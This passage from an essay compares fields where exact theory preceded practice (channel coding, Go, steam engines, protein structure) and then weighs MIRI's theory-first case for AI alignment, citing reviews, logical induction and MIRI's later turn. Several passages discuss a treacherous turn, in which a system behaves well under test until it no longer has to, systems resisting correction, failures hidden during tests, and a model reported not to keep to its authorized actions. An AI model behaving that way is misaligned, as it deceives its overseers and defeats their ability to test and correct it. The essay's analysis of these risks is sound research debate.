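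The axioms also don't specify which probabilities to assign, as an unbounded solution would have to. One forecaster can give rain a probability of 10% and another 90%, and both can satisfy every axiom. Solomonoff's method is closer to an ideal procedure for handling uncertainty, since it determines the probabilities once someone has chosen a universal machine. Kolmogorov complained in 1963 that the mathematical success of his axioms had led many mathematicians to lose interest in how probability applies to the world.

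### Random codes for noisy channels

Shannon's own work on communication may be the closest parallel to chess, though Soares does not use it. In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), Shannon studied how to send messages through a channel that introduces random errors.

Suppose a channel flips 1% of the bits it carries. The obvious remedy is to send each bit several times and have the receiver take the majority. With three copies, about one bit in 3,400 is still wrong. With five, the error rate falls to about one in 100,000, but the message takes five times as long to send. If repetition were the only method, the error rate could approach zero only if the speed of communication did too.

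Shannon proved that one can do far better. Every channel has a capacity, and at any speed below it, a long enough code makes the error rate as low as one likes. For a channel that flips each bit with probability *p*, the capacity is

1 + *p* log₂ *p* + (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

message bits for each bit sent. When *p* is 1%, this is about 0.92, so the sender needs to give up only a little more than 8% of the channel's speed.

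His proof amounts to an unbounded solution:

1. For every possible message, choose a long string of bits at random, called a codeword. Give the sender and the receiver the same list.
2. Send the codeword for the message.
3. Compare what arrives with every codeword on the list, and choose the one most likely to have produced it. On this channel, that is the one that differs in the fewest places.

In a long string, the noise will flip close to 1% of the bits, so the received string will be near the right codeword. The other codewords are random, so unless the list is too long, they are very unlikely to be as near. Shannon averaged the error over all possible lists and showed that this average approaches zero as the codewords get longer. At least one list must do as well as the average, and he noted that almost all lists come close to the ideal.

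A message of 1,000 bits has 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹, possible values. Nobody could store a list with a codeword for each one, let alone compare them all with the received string. The list is like Shannon's chess dictionary, and the comparison is like his full search. He wrote that following the method of the proof was "generally impractical", and suspected that the difficulty was related to constructing something that behaves like a random sequence.

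### From Hamming codes to turbo codes

The same paper included a practical code by Richard Hamming, a colleague of Shannon's at Bell Labs. It sends four message bits in a block of seven. Number the positions 1 to 7 and put the message in positions 3, 5, 6 and 7. Then choose the remaining three bits so that each of these groups contains an even number of ones:

- positions 4, 5, 6 and 7
- positions 2, 3, 6 and 7
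- positions 1, 3, 5 and 7

The message 1, 0, 1, 1 becomes 0110011. Suppose noise flips the sixth bit and 0110001 arrives. The first two groups now have an odd number of ones and the third an even number. Writing 1 for odd and 0 for even gives 110, which is binary for 6, the position of the error. The receiver can find the error with only three checks, without a list of codewords.

Hamming's method owes nothing to random codes, and his short codes do not get close to capacity on most channels. For a radio signal in steady random noise, the capacity in bits per second is

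*W* log₂(1 + *S*/*N*),

where *W* is the bandwidth and *S*/*N* is the ratio of signal power to noise power. Engineers can therefore measure a code by how much more power it needs than the theoretical minimum. According to Costello and Forney (2006), in *Channel Coding*, a signal without any coding needs about 13 times the minimum energy per bit to keep errors down to one bit in 100,000, if bandwidth is unlimited. Hamming codes reduce the requirement by a factor of two at most.

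For the first couple of decades, most researchers designed codes by algebra. They tried to maximize the number of places in which any two codewords differ, because this guarantees that the receiver can correct a certain number of errors. Some of the results were extremely useful, such as the Reed–Solomon codes of 1960, which were used in both the Voyager spacecraft and the compact disc. But Costello and Forney say that maximizing this distance was not the way to approach Shannon's limit. At a workshop in 1971, one speaker told his fellow coding theorists that they had become a small, inbred group, isolated from reality for too long. Irwin Jacobs, who went on to lead a coding company, held up a computer chip and said that it was the future of coding.

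Other researchers started from Shannon's random codes and looked for structure that would make codes easier to use. In 1955 Peter Elias showed that codes with a simple structure, including convolutional codes, do as well on average as completely random ones. Andrew Viterbi introduced a decoding method for convolutional codes in 1967 as a step in a mathematical proof. Others soon recognized that it always finds the most likely codeword without trying every one, and an engineer at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory saw that it was practical for short codes. Like alpha-beta pruning, the method gives the result of an exhaustive search with much less work, but it came from theory.

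Elias's student Robert Gallager developed low-density parity-check (LDPC) codes around 1960. He wanted random-like codes that a receiver could decode in practice, a requirement that Shannon's proof had ignored. According to MIT News, researchers at the time often relied on claims about hypothetical ideal decoders, whereas Gallager first asked how to design a good decoding algorithm and then which codes it could handle.

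His codes use many parity checks like Hamming's, but each check involves only a few bits of a very long codeword. The decoding method is easiest to see when the channel loses bits instead of flipping them. Suppose *a* + *b* + *c* and *c* + *d* + *e* must both be even, and the receiver gets *a* = 1, *b* = 0 and *e* = 1, but loses *c* and *d*. The second check has two unknowns, so it can't be solved yet. The first gives *c* = 1, and then the second gives *d* = 0. On a channel that flips bits, the decoder similarly passes probabilities between checks and bits until they settle. The work for each pass is proportional to the length of the codeword, while exhaustive decoding takes twice as long for every additional message bit.

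Computers in the 1960s were too slow for this, and coding researchers largely forgot Gallager's work for more than 30 years. Costello and Forney attribute the early neglect to the technology but find it harder to explain why it lasted until the mid-1990s. According to Science News, the best codes of the early 1990s typically sent information at about half the speed that Shannon's theorem allowed.

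In 1993 Claude Berrou, Alain Glavieux and Punya Thitimajshima announced turbo codes. The sender encodes the message once in its original order and once after shuffling it. The receiver has a decoder for each version, and the two decoders pass estimates back and forth, each using the other's to improve its own. Turbo codes needed about 17% more power than the theoretical minimum, compared with nearly 80% more for the NASA standard of the 1970s. Many experts thought there had to be a mistake, but other laboratories confirmed the result within a year.

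Berrou was a professor of circuit design. MIT News reports that he and Glavieux found the codes largely by trial and error and had no elegant explanation for why they worked so well. But Costello and Forney write that the inventors also drew on the theoretical work of Gérard Battail, who had long argued for random-like codes, and the shuffling makes turbo codes somewhat random. Researchers then rediscovered LDPC codes and improved them until, in a simulation with codewords of ten million bits, they needed only about 1% more power than the minimum. 5G mobile networks use LDPC codes for users' data, according to ABI Research's *5G NR Coding Schemes* (2022).

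Turbo codes came 45 years after Shannon's theorem, close to the 47 years between his chess paper and Deep Blue. But the theorem gave engineers a number to compare their results with, which the exact solution to chess did not give programmers. Engineers knew that much better codes were possible before anyone had found them, and later that there was little left to gain. This is better evidence for the guidance claim than anything in the chess paper's paragraph on perfect play.

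### Go

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, trying to surround territory. Some versions of the rules forbid any move that repeats an earlier position of the whole board, so every game ends. Under those rules, Shannon's full search works for Go as well as for chess once a programmer replaces the rules of chess with those of Go. The usual estimates of about 250 legal moves per position and 150 moves per game give around 10³⁶⁰ lines of play.

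Good Go programs took much longer to develop. A program by Albert Zobrist could beat beginners in the late 1960s, but in 1998, a year after Deep Blue's victory, a strong amateur gave one of the leading programs a head start of 29 stones and still won. Part of the problem was that Go has many more legal moves per turn. Even in the best case, alpha-beta pruning leaves about 31 million positions to evaluate in a six-ply search of Go, compared with 54,000 in chess.

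Evaluating positions was a greater obstacle. Counting the pieces gives a rough idea of who is winning at chess, but in Go, whether a large group of stones survives can depend on moves far ahead. Nobody could write a fast formula that judged this well. In 2006 Rémi Coulom's program Crazy Stone made progress by playing many partly random games from a position to the end and averaging the results. DeepMind's AlphaGo, a predecessor of AlphaZero, combined this kind of search with neural networks and beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in 2016.

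Checkers has the same unbounded solution. The program Chinook won a world championship in 1994, and its developers proved in 2007 that perfect play leads to a draw. The idea of full search dates from 1950 at the latest, and champion-level programs followed 44 years after that date in checkers, 47 in chess and 66 in Go. The delay depended on the size of the game and the difficulty of evaluating positions, neither of which affects whether someone can state the full search.

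### Steam engines

Thomas Newcomen built a working steam engine in 1712 to pump water out of mines. It wasted a lot of heat because each stroke cooled the cylinder, which the next stroke had to reheat. James Watt noticed this while working on a model of the engine. In 1769 he patented a separate chamber for cooling the steam, which cut coal use by more than half.

The French engineer Sadi Carnot published his theory of heat engines in 1824, more than a century after Newcomen's engine. He described an ideal engine and argued that no other engine working between the same two temperatures could be more efficient. In modern terms, the largest fraction of the heat that an engine can turn into work is

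1 − *T*_cold / *T*_hot,

with temperatures measured from absolute zero. For steam at 150 °C (423 K) and a condenser at 40 °C (313 K), the limit is 1 − 313/423, or 26%. An engine can reach it only by running infinitely slowly, so Carnot's engine is impractical for a different reason than Shannon's full search.

Carnot wrongly believed that heat was a fluid that could not be created or destroyed, but he was right that there is a limit to how efficient a heat engine can be. In the 1890s Rudolf Diesel tried to build an engine that followed Carnot's ideal cycle. He couldn't, but he kept the high compression that the theory had led him to, and his 1897 engine was far more efficient than the steam engines of the time.

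### Protein structure

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and biologists want to predict the shape from the sequence. In principle, physics determines the shape. Erwin Schrödinger published the basic equation of quantum mechanics in 1926, and three years later Paul Dirac wrote that the laws behind all of chemistry were known and the only difficulty was solving the equations, which were too complicated. Shannon later said much the same about chess, which can be solved exactly in principle but requires too much computation in practice.

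A protein of 100 amino acids would have 3¹⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷, possible shapes if each amino acid could take only three positions relative to its neighbors. In 1969 the biologist Cyrus Levinthal pointed out that real proteins fold far too quickly to try them all.

Researchers have simulated protein folding with simplified physics, and in 2011 a purpose-built supercomputer used such simulations to fold a dozen small proteins. But the most successful methods have relied on known structures. In 1969 researchers modelled one protein on the measured shape of a related one. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which won an international prediction contest by a wide margin in 2020, learned from about 170,000 structures already determined in laboratories. It also compares related proteins from many species, because two amino acids that tend to change together during evolution probably touch in the folded protein.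 Its designers used some facts about molecular geometry, but the program does not approximately solve Schrödinger's equation.

### Comparing the cases

The table gives an early useful practice and a later milestone for each field, because the choice between them affects the result.

| Field | Exact account | First useful practice | Later milestone | Did practice use concepts from the theory? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
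| Chess | 1950 | 1914, a machine for one endgame | 1997, Deep Blue | Yes, minimax |
| Computation | 1936 | 1890 or earlier, punched-card machines | 1945, ENIAC | Unclear at first, yes later |
| Probability | 1933 | 1762 or earlier, life insurance | Statistics and finance since 1933 | Not at first, sometimes later |
| Channel coding | 1948 | 19th century, repeated telegrams | 1993, turbo codes | Yes, the limit and random-like codes |
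| Go | 1950 or earlier | Late 1960s, programs that beat beginners | 2016, AlphaGo | In part, tree search |
| Steam engines | 1824 | 1712, Newcomen's engine | 1897, Diesel's engine | Not at first, yes later |
| Protein structure | 1926 | 1969, copying related proteins | 2020, AlphaFold 2 | Very little |

The exact account came first only in Go and protein structure if "practical" means useful for anything at all, but in all seven fields if it means the later milestone. Almost any theory can come first when compared with a later milestone, since people keep improving their methods and there is usually some later achievement to choose. Soares makes chess a clear case of theory coming first by comparing Shannon's paper with Deep Blue rather than with Torres y Quevedo's machine.

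"Exact" is just as flexible. If it means an unbounded solution, as it does in chess, three of the cases don't qualify. Kolmogorov's axioms and Carnot's limit are not programs, and Turing and Church defined computation without solving a particular practical task. The remaining cases are chess, Go, channel coding and, if simulating the physics counts, protein structure. In those four, the exact solution came 45 to 94 years before the milestone. But a brute-force method for these problems is easy to write down once someone has specified the task, so it isn't surprising that it came early.

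Flight could count as an example for or against theory coming first. Claude-Louis Navier and George Stokes had found equations for the flow of air by 1845, before the Wright brothers flew in 1903. But the brothers couldn't solve those equations for a wing, so they tested small models in a wind tunnel instead. The overall answer also depends on which other examples someone picks. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published the rocket equation more than 50 years before the first satellite, but Edward Jenner introduced vaccination in 1796, decades before the germ theory of disease.

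Seven cases chosen because they are well known can't show what usually happens. Soares's list also contains only successes. He writes that many people who set out to find foundations for a new field have succeeded, but the success rate also depends on how many tried and failed, and failed theories are easy to forget. The algebraic approach to coding is a partial example of a failure. It produced valuable codes, but for two decades many of the field's best mathematicians worked toward a goal that did not lead to Shannon's limit.

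The cases support the weaker claim that theory can come decades early and still be useful. Channel coding is the best example, and computation is another. MIRI's plan requires only that this be possible, but how likely it is also matters.

### Whether theorists mostly follow engineers

Some of MIRI's critics say its writers have the usual order backward. The critics think theory and practice normally advance together, and that theorists spend more of their time explaining what engineers have built and using the explanation to improve it. They argue that developing a theory of devices that already work is much easier than inventing a field without any experiments, and point out that Babbage and the makers of business machines came before Turing.

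Steam engines fit this description well, and turbo codes partly do. Engineers found turbo codes by experiment. Theorists then developed methods for analysing such decoders, and those methods led to LDPC codes that came even closer to the Shannon limit. Viterbi's decoding method, by contrast, began in a proof and later became a NASA standard.

Engineers learned from Shannon's channel coding theorem how much improvement was possible, 45 years before anyone knew how to achieve most of it. This is a counterexample to the critics' further claim that a theory that ignores practical constraints is useless until it is nearly complete.

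The best reply on MIRI's behalf is that theory matters most where failed trials can do serious harm. Soares does not dispute that trial and error has produced many useful AI systems, but he thinks people would need much more confidence in a superintelligent agent before testing it. In most of the cases above, failure did little harm. A bad code wastes a simulation, a bad Go program loses a game, and a laboratory can later correct a wrong protein structure. The success of trial and error in such fields is weak evidence that it would work in a field where the first serious mistake could leave no chance to try again.

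However, a failed test can do less harm than a failure in use. A bad code could ruin a space mission, but engineers can try thousands of codes on the ground first, because the noise in deep-space communication is simple and they can reproduce it. Tinkering is safe when tests resemble real conditions closely enough, and Soares's argument depends on the assumption that tests of a superintelligent system would not.

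People used steam boilers without an adequate theory, even though explosions killed thousands of people during the nineteenth century. Carnot's theory did not help because it concerned efficiency, not the strength of a boiler. After a boiler explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people in 1905, the state and then the country's mechanical engineers wrote detailed rules for boilers, based largely on experience.

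Nuclear physics is a more favorable example for MIRI. Before Enrico Fermi's team started the first nuclear reactor in Chicago in 1942, they had a theory of how a chain reaction would grow and how to control it. They needed both this theory and measurements of the neutrons, which they took as they built the reactor layer by layer and used to predict when the reaction would sustain itself.

Even a good theory can omit something important. In 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb that was about two and a half times as powerful as its designers had predicted, because they had overlooked a reaction in one form of the lithium it contained. Fallout reached inhabited islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. The harm that mistakes can cause is a good reason to want a theory first, but it doesn't make the theory more likely to be complete or ready in time.

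## Whether the chess example carries over to alignment

The rules of chess define a win, so Shannon did not have to decide what a chess program should aim for. A program can also check a finished game against those rules. People who work on alignment disagree about what a very capable AI system should aim for. Even where they agree, nobody knows how to write the aim down so that a program could check the result.

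### A goal that nobody can state

The chess comparison bears mainly on one part of the alignment problem, building an agent that keeps to its goals, which is one of the three challenges in MIRI's research agenda. MIRI called its work on this challenge highly reliable agent design. The work was theoretical and studied how an ideal agent should reason and decide, including how it can learn about a world that contains it, how it should choose when copies of it are choosing too, and how it can trust a successor. Soares's diamond example isolates the same part of the problem by supplying a simple goal. Even with a complete theory of such agents, people would still have to work out what the agents should pursue.

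Some researchers think the goal doesn't need to be stated exactly. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, argued that a system needs only a vague understanding of people to know that they don't want it to kill them. Many imperfect models of what people want would still lead it to ask them questions and avoid manipulating them, and people could then correct the remaining errors. Shannon's evaluation function was also rough. It counted a queen as nine pawns, which isn't exactly right in every position, but a program that uses this value can play reasonable chess.

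MIRI's researchers worry that a measure may match people's wishes when a weak system pursues it but stop matching them when a strong one does, because the strong system can reach outcomes the weak one could not. Chess offers little evidence about this. If a program starts choosing moves that have high estimates but don't help it win, its programmers will find out from its results.

### Losing games and learning from them

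Chess programmers could also learn from their mistakes, because a bad move could do no worse than lose a game. Deep Blue lost its first match to Kasparov in 1996, and the team used the defeat to improve the machine. Thompson played hundreds of games between copies of Belle, and AlphaZero played tens of millions against itself. MIRI argues that developers of a powerful AI may not get a second try, because a system that resists correction could make its first serious failure permanent.

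This is a good reason to want a theory before building such a system. But chess does not show that a theory can get a program right the first time. Shannon had the exact solution in 1950, and programmers then spent 47 years on trial and error. He expected selective search to do better than searching every move, and programmers learned otherwise only by playing programs against each other. Deep Blue lost its first match against Kasparov in 1996 and won the rematch in 1997, so it would have failed if it had been allowed only one match.

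In *MIRI's Approach*, Soares calls extensive testing essential but not sufficient, and wants people to understand how a system searches for solutions before they let it act in the real world. Chess programmers used theory and testing together, and theory rarely made testing unnecessary.

Endgame databases come closest to Shannon's exact solution. If a programmer has done the backward calculation correctly, nobody needs to play a game to know that the database gives perfect advice, because it includes every position in the endgames it covers and the rules of chess are complete. The designers of an AI system for the real world can't list every situation it will face, and they don't have a complete set of rules.

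In a comment on *MIRI's Approach*, Jacob Cannell suggested testing AI systems for safety long before they are superintelligent. He imagined starting with a population of a hundred childlike AIs and spreading the safest designs as the population became larger and more intelligent. Soares endorsed another reader's reply that such tests help only if the safety they demonstrate still holds when the system gets more computing resources. Cannell answered that people could test this as they scaled the system up. He also asked whether anyone could guarantee the safety of future human populations.

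The chess example partly supports Cannell. The rough calculation that Thompson recalled from Belle's time gave a search depth close to the one at which Deep Blue later won. But a chess program has no reason to play differently in a practice game than in a championship. A system that knew people were testing it might behave well until it no longer had to, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a treacherous turn. People can learn from dangerous failures that show up in weak systems, much as chess programmers did, but tests of weak systems are misleading if the failures appear only in strong ones.

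### Whether there is an exact solution to approximate

When MIRI released the first version of its agenda at the end of 2014, one reader told Soares that safety and capability must develop together. In this reader's experience, even a primitive prototype was immensely valuable for thinking about safety. Soares replied that although a practical chess program is much easier to write with a computer at hand, Shannon's unbounded solution was still great progress over what Poe knew. He agreed that a prototype of a generally intelligent system would help, but since nobody had one, he thought it would be imprudent to neglect safety research until somebody did.

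That answer was reasonable in 2014 but is weaker now. Soares thought the AI systems of the time were too far from general intelligence for safety work on them to be of much use later. Researchers can now experiment on language models that converse, write programs and carry out long tasks. These models may differ in important ways from the systems MIRI worries about, but they are much closer to a prototype than anything available in 2014.

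Another reader asked what chess had to do with general intelligence. This reader pointed out that people in bridge building and aviation knew the basic physics and still needed experiments, because materials and airflow were too complicated to work out from first principles. Soares accepted that experiments are necessary both before and after the theory, but thought general intelligence still needed the kind of conceptual tools Shannon had supplied for chess.

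The same reader doubted that general intelligence has an ideal form and suggested that it might be a large collection of heuristics that keeps changing as a person or machine learns. In chess, an evaluation function approximates the exact value of a position, but heuristics of this kind may have nothing comparable to approximate. Soares replied by asking what the heuristics were for. He argued that someone who could describe a practical way to generate good heuristics could also describe one for an unlimited computer, which is the necessity claim in its trivial sense.

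Soares conceded that people could probably produce general intelligence by improving heuristics, as evolution did. He compared this to breeding a chess program with a genetic algorithm, which he did not expect to be the shortest or safest path to superhuman chess. Three years later, AlphaZero went from random play to superhuman chess within hours of training. It used a different kind of training and a tree search, so it doesn't strictly contradict Soares, but training turned out to be a much shorter path than he suggested. Chess can't show whether training is a less safe path, because a chess program that fails does no harm beyond losing the game.

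Other critics objected to the assumption of unlimited computing power. Soares told Cannell that extra computing power can't make a problem harder, because a programmer can always leave it unused. Kaj Sotala, another commenter on *MIRI’s Approach*, replied that the assumption could still lead researchers to focus on the wrong questions. AIXI can work everything out from the most detailed model of the world, while a real system has to switch between rough and detailed models depending on how much precision it needs.

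Sotala argued that the diamond machine poses a different problem when its computing power is limited. If the machine has unlimited computing power, its designers ask what it should do when the one true model of the world turns out to have no item called a carbon atom. A limited machine has no single true model, so its designers would have to make sure that it connects the right parts of its detailed model to the idea of a carbon atom in its rougher one. Sotala expected ordinary AI researchers to solve this problem, because no general AI could work without a solution.

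Bill Benzon, who contrasted chess with language in 2026, treats limited resources as part of the definition of intelligence. He relies on a 1975 paper on object recognition by Miriam Yevick. She found that step-by-step symbolic processing is most efficient for geometrically simple objects and neural networks for complex ones. A theory that assumes unlimited computing power gives no reason to prefer one to the other, just as Shannon's exact solution did not help programmers choose between full-width and selective search. But a theory can ignore limits on computing power and still be useful, as Shannon's noisy-channel theorem was.

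Soares offered an example from AI itself, the expert systems of the 1970s, which used many ad hoc rules to draw conclusions from databases of facts. He wrote that their builders would have been wrong to say the world was too messy for anything better. Judea Pearl and others connected this kind of reasoning to probability theory, and their methods replaced a whole class of ad hoc ones. Cannell thought Soares overstated the change. In his account, the new methods quickly took over only in a few areas, such as medical diagnosis, and expert systems dominated most others until neural networks began to replace them.

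### Open Philanthropy's 2016 reviews

In 2016 Open Philanthropy, which recommends grants to donors, asked MIRI for five of its best recent results to try to find out how valuable MIRI's theory was. Four concerned logical uncertainty, the problem of assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too long to prove or disprove. The fifth concerned programs that reason about programs like themselves.

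The four technical advisors who took part were Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei. Two of them reviewed each of the four papers. Open Philanthropy also commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student. MIRI had not yet written up the remaining result, logical induction, so only Christiano and Daniel Dewey, a program officer, reviewed it, after an in-person presentation. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research agenda.

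Overall, the reviewers found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". Open Philanthropy's summary compared the five results to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. The advisors generally did not think solving the agenda's problems would be crucial for reducing AI risks. They strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years.

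Open Philanthropy said its judgment of the agenda's relevance was particularly tentative. Christiano had thought about these questions longer than the other advisors, and he tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI's work. Open Philanthropy considered a grant of $1.5 million a year for two years but recommended $500,000.

A paper by Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar got a much better reception. It considered a program that installs a new version of itself only after proving that the new version is safe. The new version must be able to do the same for the next one. Gödel's incompleteness theorems make this difficult, because a consistent logical system that can express arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. Their approach allows a limited number of updates. A program that can approve five generations of successors can approve one that can approve four, and so on. They implemented the logic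 in a theorem prover, a program that checks formal proofs.

In Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), the outside reviewer of this paper estimated that only about 20 people in the world had the background to begin such a project immediately. The reviewer also noted that nobody had tried the method on an actual program that updates itself. One of the advisors expected people to build systems that learn to reason well through training and whose reliability is "ultimately an empirical question". Companies develop language models in much this way today.

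Soares quotes an advisor who preferred a different kind of research, with double Q-learning as an example. Q-learning is a common way for a program to learn how valuable each possible action is. It treats the highest estimate as the value of the best action, which makes it too optimistic. Suppose two actions are both worth 0, and each estimate is equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low. The higher of the two estimates is 1 three-quarters of the time and −1 one-quarter of the time, so on average it is

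3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × (−1) = 0.5.

Double Q-learning keeps two sets of estimates and uses one to choose an action and the other to value it, so in this example the average is 0, which is correct. The advisor pointed out that this had improved the performance of modern systems. Researchers had used mathematics to explain a flaw in a practical algorithm and find a remedy, without a theory of ideal agents. Soares agreed that such work was worthwhile, but he expected ordinary machine learning researchers to do it without MIRI.

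The reviews did not surprise Soares, who had estimated beforehand a 20% chance that outside reviewers would rate one of the papers as good and an 8% chance for another. MIRI also predicted that reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made substantial progress, because they would not have enough time to discuss the work with the researchers. If so, the low ratings are weak evidence about MIRI's progress, but outsiders also had no quick way to tell whether it was making any.

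Soares thought that he and the advisors both expected people, by default, to build the first smarter-than-human systems without a principled understanding of how those systems reason. He thought they disagreed about how hard it would be to align such systems without that understanding, and about whether basic research could change which kind of AI came first. Nobody had to align Deep Blue, so the chess example provides no evidence about how hard alignment is.

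### Dewey's assessment and Soares's reply

Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, published his own assessment of highly reliable agent design in 2017. He accepted much of MIRI's argument, including that AIXI and similar theories were unsatisfying accounts of how an AI system should reason, that people might be unable to intervene once some systems became advanced enough, and that some design mistakes would be catastrophic.

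But Dewey doubted that MIRI's kind of theory would help. MIRI was looking for what he called complete axiomatic descriptions, which fully capture some aspect of reasoning using principles that are desirable in themselves. He had found no case of anyone using such a description to predict, explain or fix a problem in a real AI system, or to design a system that avoided one. AIXI was close to what MIRI wanted, but it did not seem to have been applicable to real systems. Dewey acknowledged that people might not have tried hard enough.

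He estimated a roughly 20% chance that MIRI's theory would significantly help people build aligned AI if it reached maturity and there was little other alignment research. He lowered this to about 10% because he expected other research to make the theory less necessary. He thought the most promising alternative was to train systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of.

These numbers are personal judgments, and Dewey expected parts of his assessment to turn out to be wrong. He thought MIRI's researchers had more than a 1% chance of being closer to the truth than he was. He also supported funding some of the work, because few other people were likely to do it. One reader suggested that the alternative looked more promising mainly because it was newer and fewer people had criticized it.

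Soares replied that AIXI had had little influence partly because it combined ideas that AI researchers already used, such as preferring simple explanations and searching a tree of possible actions, so it added little for someone who knew them. He considered the work of Shannon, Turing and Bayes clearer examples of useful basic theory, which helps people choose the right tools and judge whether they are making progress. He hoped that a theory of logical uncertainty would be useful in the way Bayesian probability is in machine learning.

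Soares's examples do not fully answer Dewey's question about complete descriptions of AI systems. Turing's theory does not describe how any particular system should reason, and Bayes's rule describes how to revise probabilities but not how to choose actions. Shannon's full search is a complete description of perfect play. Soares could have offered alpha-beta pruning as a partial answer, because the proof that it agrees with minimax justified using it in working programs.

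His explanation of AIXI also weakens the case for starting with ideal agents. If researchers were already using AIXI's main ideas, they did not need to define the ideal agent before doing practical work.

Soares compared design mistakes in AI systems to a choice that the designers of the C programming language made in the early 1970s. C marks the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length, and decades later this was still a major source of security flaws. But he did not think catastrophe was the most likely result of a serious flaw. The system might not work, or its developers might easily see that it was misaligned but be unable to fix it in any reasonable time. If he is right, developers would often get a chance to learn from failures before releasing a system, as chess programmers did. The danger would come from failures they missed or from running out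 of time.

### Practical programs based on AIXI

At least one working program came from AIXI. In 2011 Joel Veness, Marcus Hutter and colleagues published an approximation of it that could run on an ordinary computer. It makes two main substitutions:

- Instead of all programs, it considers only models that predict the next bit from a limited number of recent bits, and it uses a method from data compression to average over them quickly.
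- Instead of evaluating every plan, it samples plans with a form of Monte Carlo tree search, as AlphaZero later did.

The program built by Veness and his colleagues learned from experience, without being given the rules, to play tic-tac-toe, a very small version of poker and several maze games. It also learned to play a version of Pac-Man in which it could see only part of the maze, though not especially well. Veness and his colleagues had started from an ideal agent and scaled it down, which is the order MIRI's writers recommend. But both methods that made the program practical already existed, and the program worked only on small problems.

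DeepMind's best-known programs use large neural networks, and AIXI is not needed to explain how they were built. AIXI may have influenced the company more through people. Hutter supervised Shane Legg's thesis, which, according to Soares, DeepMind's founders took as a sign to begin. Veness helped write the company's program for playing Atari video games. Two accomplished machine learning researchers told Dewey that AIXI was a useful source of inspiration. Inspiration was not enough for MIRI, which wanted theory that would help people judge whether a particular system was safe.

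### Logical induction

Soares explained in 2016 that logical induction grew out of two earlier methods for reasoning about mathematical statements. The first uses logical relationships, so if two statements can't both be true, it gives them probabilities that add up to at most 1, even before anyone knows whether either is true. The second uses patterns. After seeing enough digits of π, it gives a distant digit the same chance of being a 5 as of being a 3. The simple brute-force ways of achieving these two aims conflicted, but Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI then found a more general method that achieved both.

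"Logical Induction" treats probabilities as prices. If the reasoner gives a 20% probability that a certain digit of π is 5, traders can buy or sell a ticket for 20 cents that pays $1 if the digit is 5. If about one digit in ten is a 5, a trader who keeps selling such tickets at that price takes in 20 cents for each and pays out an average of 10. The reasoner has to set its prices so that no trader with an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount, so it must eventually lower the price of these tickets to about 10 cents.

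Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a program can do this for all efficient traders at once. Their program is far too slow to use, and the guarantee concerns the long run. An Open Philanthropy advisor had objected to a similar guarantee in an earlier MIRI paper because a system could satisfy it and still be dangerously overconfident today, as long as it would correct the mistake with more computing power. The advisor wanted to know whether a fixed system was behaving reasonably.

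Logical induction did improve MIRI's reputation with its funder, Open Philanthropy. A machine learning researcher whom others in the field regarded as outstanding reviewed the work very positively. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017) lists the review as a main reason for recommending a new grant of $3.75 million over three years. Most of its advisors' opinions and arguments still left Open Philanthropy skeptical of the research, but it was more confident that the research had at least some chance of being extremely valuable.

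The clearest descendants of logical induction are theoretical. In 2023 Caspar Oesterheld, Abram Demski and Vincent Conitzer developed a related theory of how an agent with limited computing power should make decisions. The Alignment Research Center, which Christiano founded, works on the related problem of estimating what a neural network will do by analysing its structure when a full proof is infeasible. No widely used AI system appears to rely on logical induction. Ten years is too short to conclude that none ever will, since Gallager's LDPC codes went largely unused for more than 30 years.

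### MIRI's later direction

MIRI itself moved away from this research. MIRI (2024) wrote that it had scaled back its ambitions for alignment research while reconsidering its strategy in 2021 and 2022. One MIRI employee, giving a personal opinion, later called the work on agent foundations a clear success because many of its ideas had become basic to discussions of agency. The employee said a separate research push in 2020 and 2021 had been worth trying but had produced essentially nothing.

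By the end of 2025, MIRI's main work was no longer mathematical. In an appeal for funds, MIRI (2025) described two teams, one for communications and one for governance, that were trying to stop the race to build superintelligence. In another version of the appeal, MIRI (2025) said it still supported a small amount of technical alignment research. In 2026 MIRI started a news and analysis channel called AI StopWatch and published a memo on the Chinese government's statements about AI governance.

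MIRI's change of direction counts against its original plan, which depended on having enough of the theory before anyone built a superintelligent system. It does not show that the theory was wrong or unnecessary, because people can need a theory and still fail to produce it in time.

Others have continued similar work. Vanessa Kosoy, who wrote one of the papers that Open Philanthropy reviewed, is still developing a mathematical theory of learning agents. In 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute started a fund for alignment research that covers both experimental work and theoretical subjects such as computational complexity and learning theory.

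### Evidence from 2026

Practical alignment research has advanced without a theory of ideal agents. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that automated AI researchers had mitigated ten selected alignment failures. This suggests that people may be able to reduce a failure by trying many remedies, once they have identified it and can measure it. Chess programmers improved their evaluation functions in much the same way, using the results of games.

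The result can't show how well the method would work on failures that nobody has identified or that a system hides during tests. It also doesn't address the problems that Soares thought would be unsafe to leave to a machine. An automated researcher's success on ten selected failures is good evidence that people can delegate some alignment work, but it does not show that they can delegate all of it.

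A month later, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was shelving the planned public release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorized to do. A leading AI company had therefore trained a very capable model without securing a basic part of alignment, which fits MIRI's view that existing methods are inadequate.

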